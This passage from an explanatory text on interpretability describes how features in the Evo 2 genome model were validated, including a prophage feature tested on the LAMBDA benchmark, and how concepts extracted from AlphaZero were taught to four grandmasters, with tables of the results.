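*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. The researchers found features associated with several kinds of biological structure, including the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. They started from concepts biologists already knew and looked for features that fired more often where those concepts were present. In the Base64 case, by contrast, researchers found the feature first and explained it later. Starting from known concepts makes interpretation easier, but it can't find features for concepts that nobody has named.

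The team checked some interpretations with artificial sequences. Cells read the coding part of a gene in groups of three letters, so adding or removing one letter shifts every group after it, just as decoding a Base64 string from the wrong character garbles the output. When the researchers introduced mutations into thousands of human coding sequences, one feature fired preferentially on these shifts and on mutations that would cut the protein short. Features for gene structure also picked out the expected parts of the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

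Their best-known example is f/19746, which fires on prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a defence. The feature kept firing when the team scrambled the letters of the spacers, so they concluded that the model associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. But scrambled spacers are no longer viral DNA, so the feature may partly respond to the repeated sequences around them, which would make "prophage" an incomplete description.

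Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), a separate group at the US National Library of Medicine and several universities, tested the feature more widely in *LAMBDA*. They used 80 bacterial genomes that contain 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and a conventional prophage-detection program scored about 0.79. The prophage label is therefore broadly right, but the feature is less reliable than a few clean examples in a familiar genome suggested.

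The same study shows how hard it can be to confirm that a model has found something new. Lindsey and colleagues collected 305 regions that at least two of the genome models they tested had flagged as prophages but the reference data did not list. They reviewed each one by hand, looking for genes that viruses use to build their shells, insert their DNA and break out of the cell.

| Verdict | Regions |
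|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak signal | 113 |
| Other inserted or mobile DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely virus | 31 |

Two-thirds of the regions were still rated "possible" or "weak" after the manual review. Prophages decay over time, and other kinds of mobile DNA resemble them, so the category's boundaries are unclear. An expert who decodes a long Base64 string almost never faces this uncertainty. The 22 likely viruses are still valuable because they suggest that the reference data is incomplete and that some of the models' apparent errors were correct.

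### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Experts can recognise much of what a model has learned about proteins and genomes. Chess is a better test of knowledge that no human has, because AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human. In the 2024 interview, Bricken cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, that a player who makes a superhuman move should be able to distil it into reasons. Hassabis had co-authored *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which tested something similar by extracting concepts from AlphaZero and trying to teach them to four of the world's best players.

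They did not use an SAE. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each concept they then found a direction *v* in the activation space that was as sparse as possible while satisfying

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ is the activation along the line of play that AlphaZero chose and *z*⁻ is the activation along a worse one. Such a direction represents something that the chosen plan has more of.

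Most of these directions failed one of the next two tests. To check that a concept could be taught, the team trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and measured how often it chose the full version's move in new ones. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. To check for novelty, they tested whether a concept was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 in every thousand concepts would pass both tests.

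Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
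| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles before and after were different, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. The human comparison was also weaker than the one for the AI student, which included training on random positions. Some of the improvement could come from practice, or from learning AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts.

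The players' comments also suggest that they understood at least some of the ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where it provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster explained that the detour was clever because the advanced pawn would become a target. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first and two of four afterwards.

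The grandmasters did not learn another concept, which involves valuing space over material. One found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

The study therefore provides modest evidence that experts can learn concepts that no human had taught them. It provides little evidence about the 97.6% of concepts that the team discarded because even another version of AlphaZero did not learn them well enough. The successful concepts also remain hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe the one with the bishop as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. That description is much vaguer than "Base64 that encodes ASCII text", and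 nobody could use it to write a program that labels new positions.
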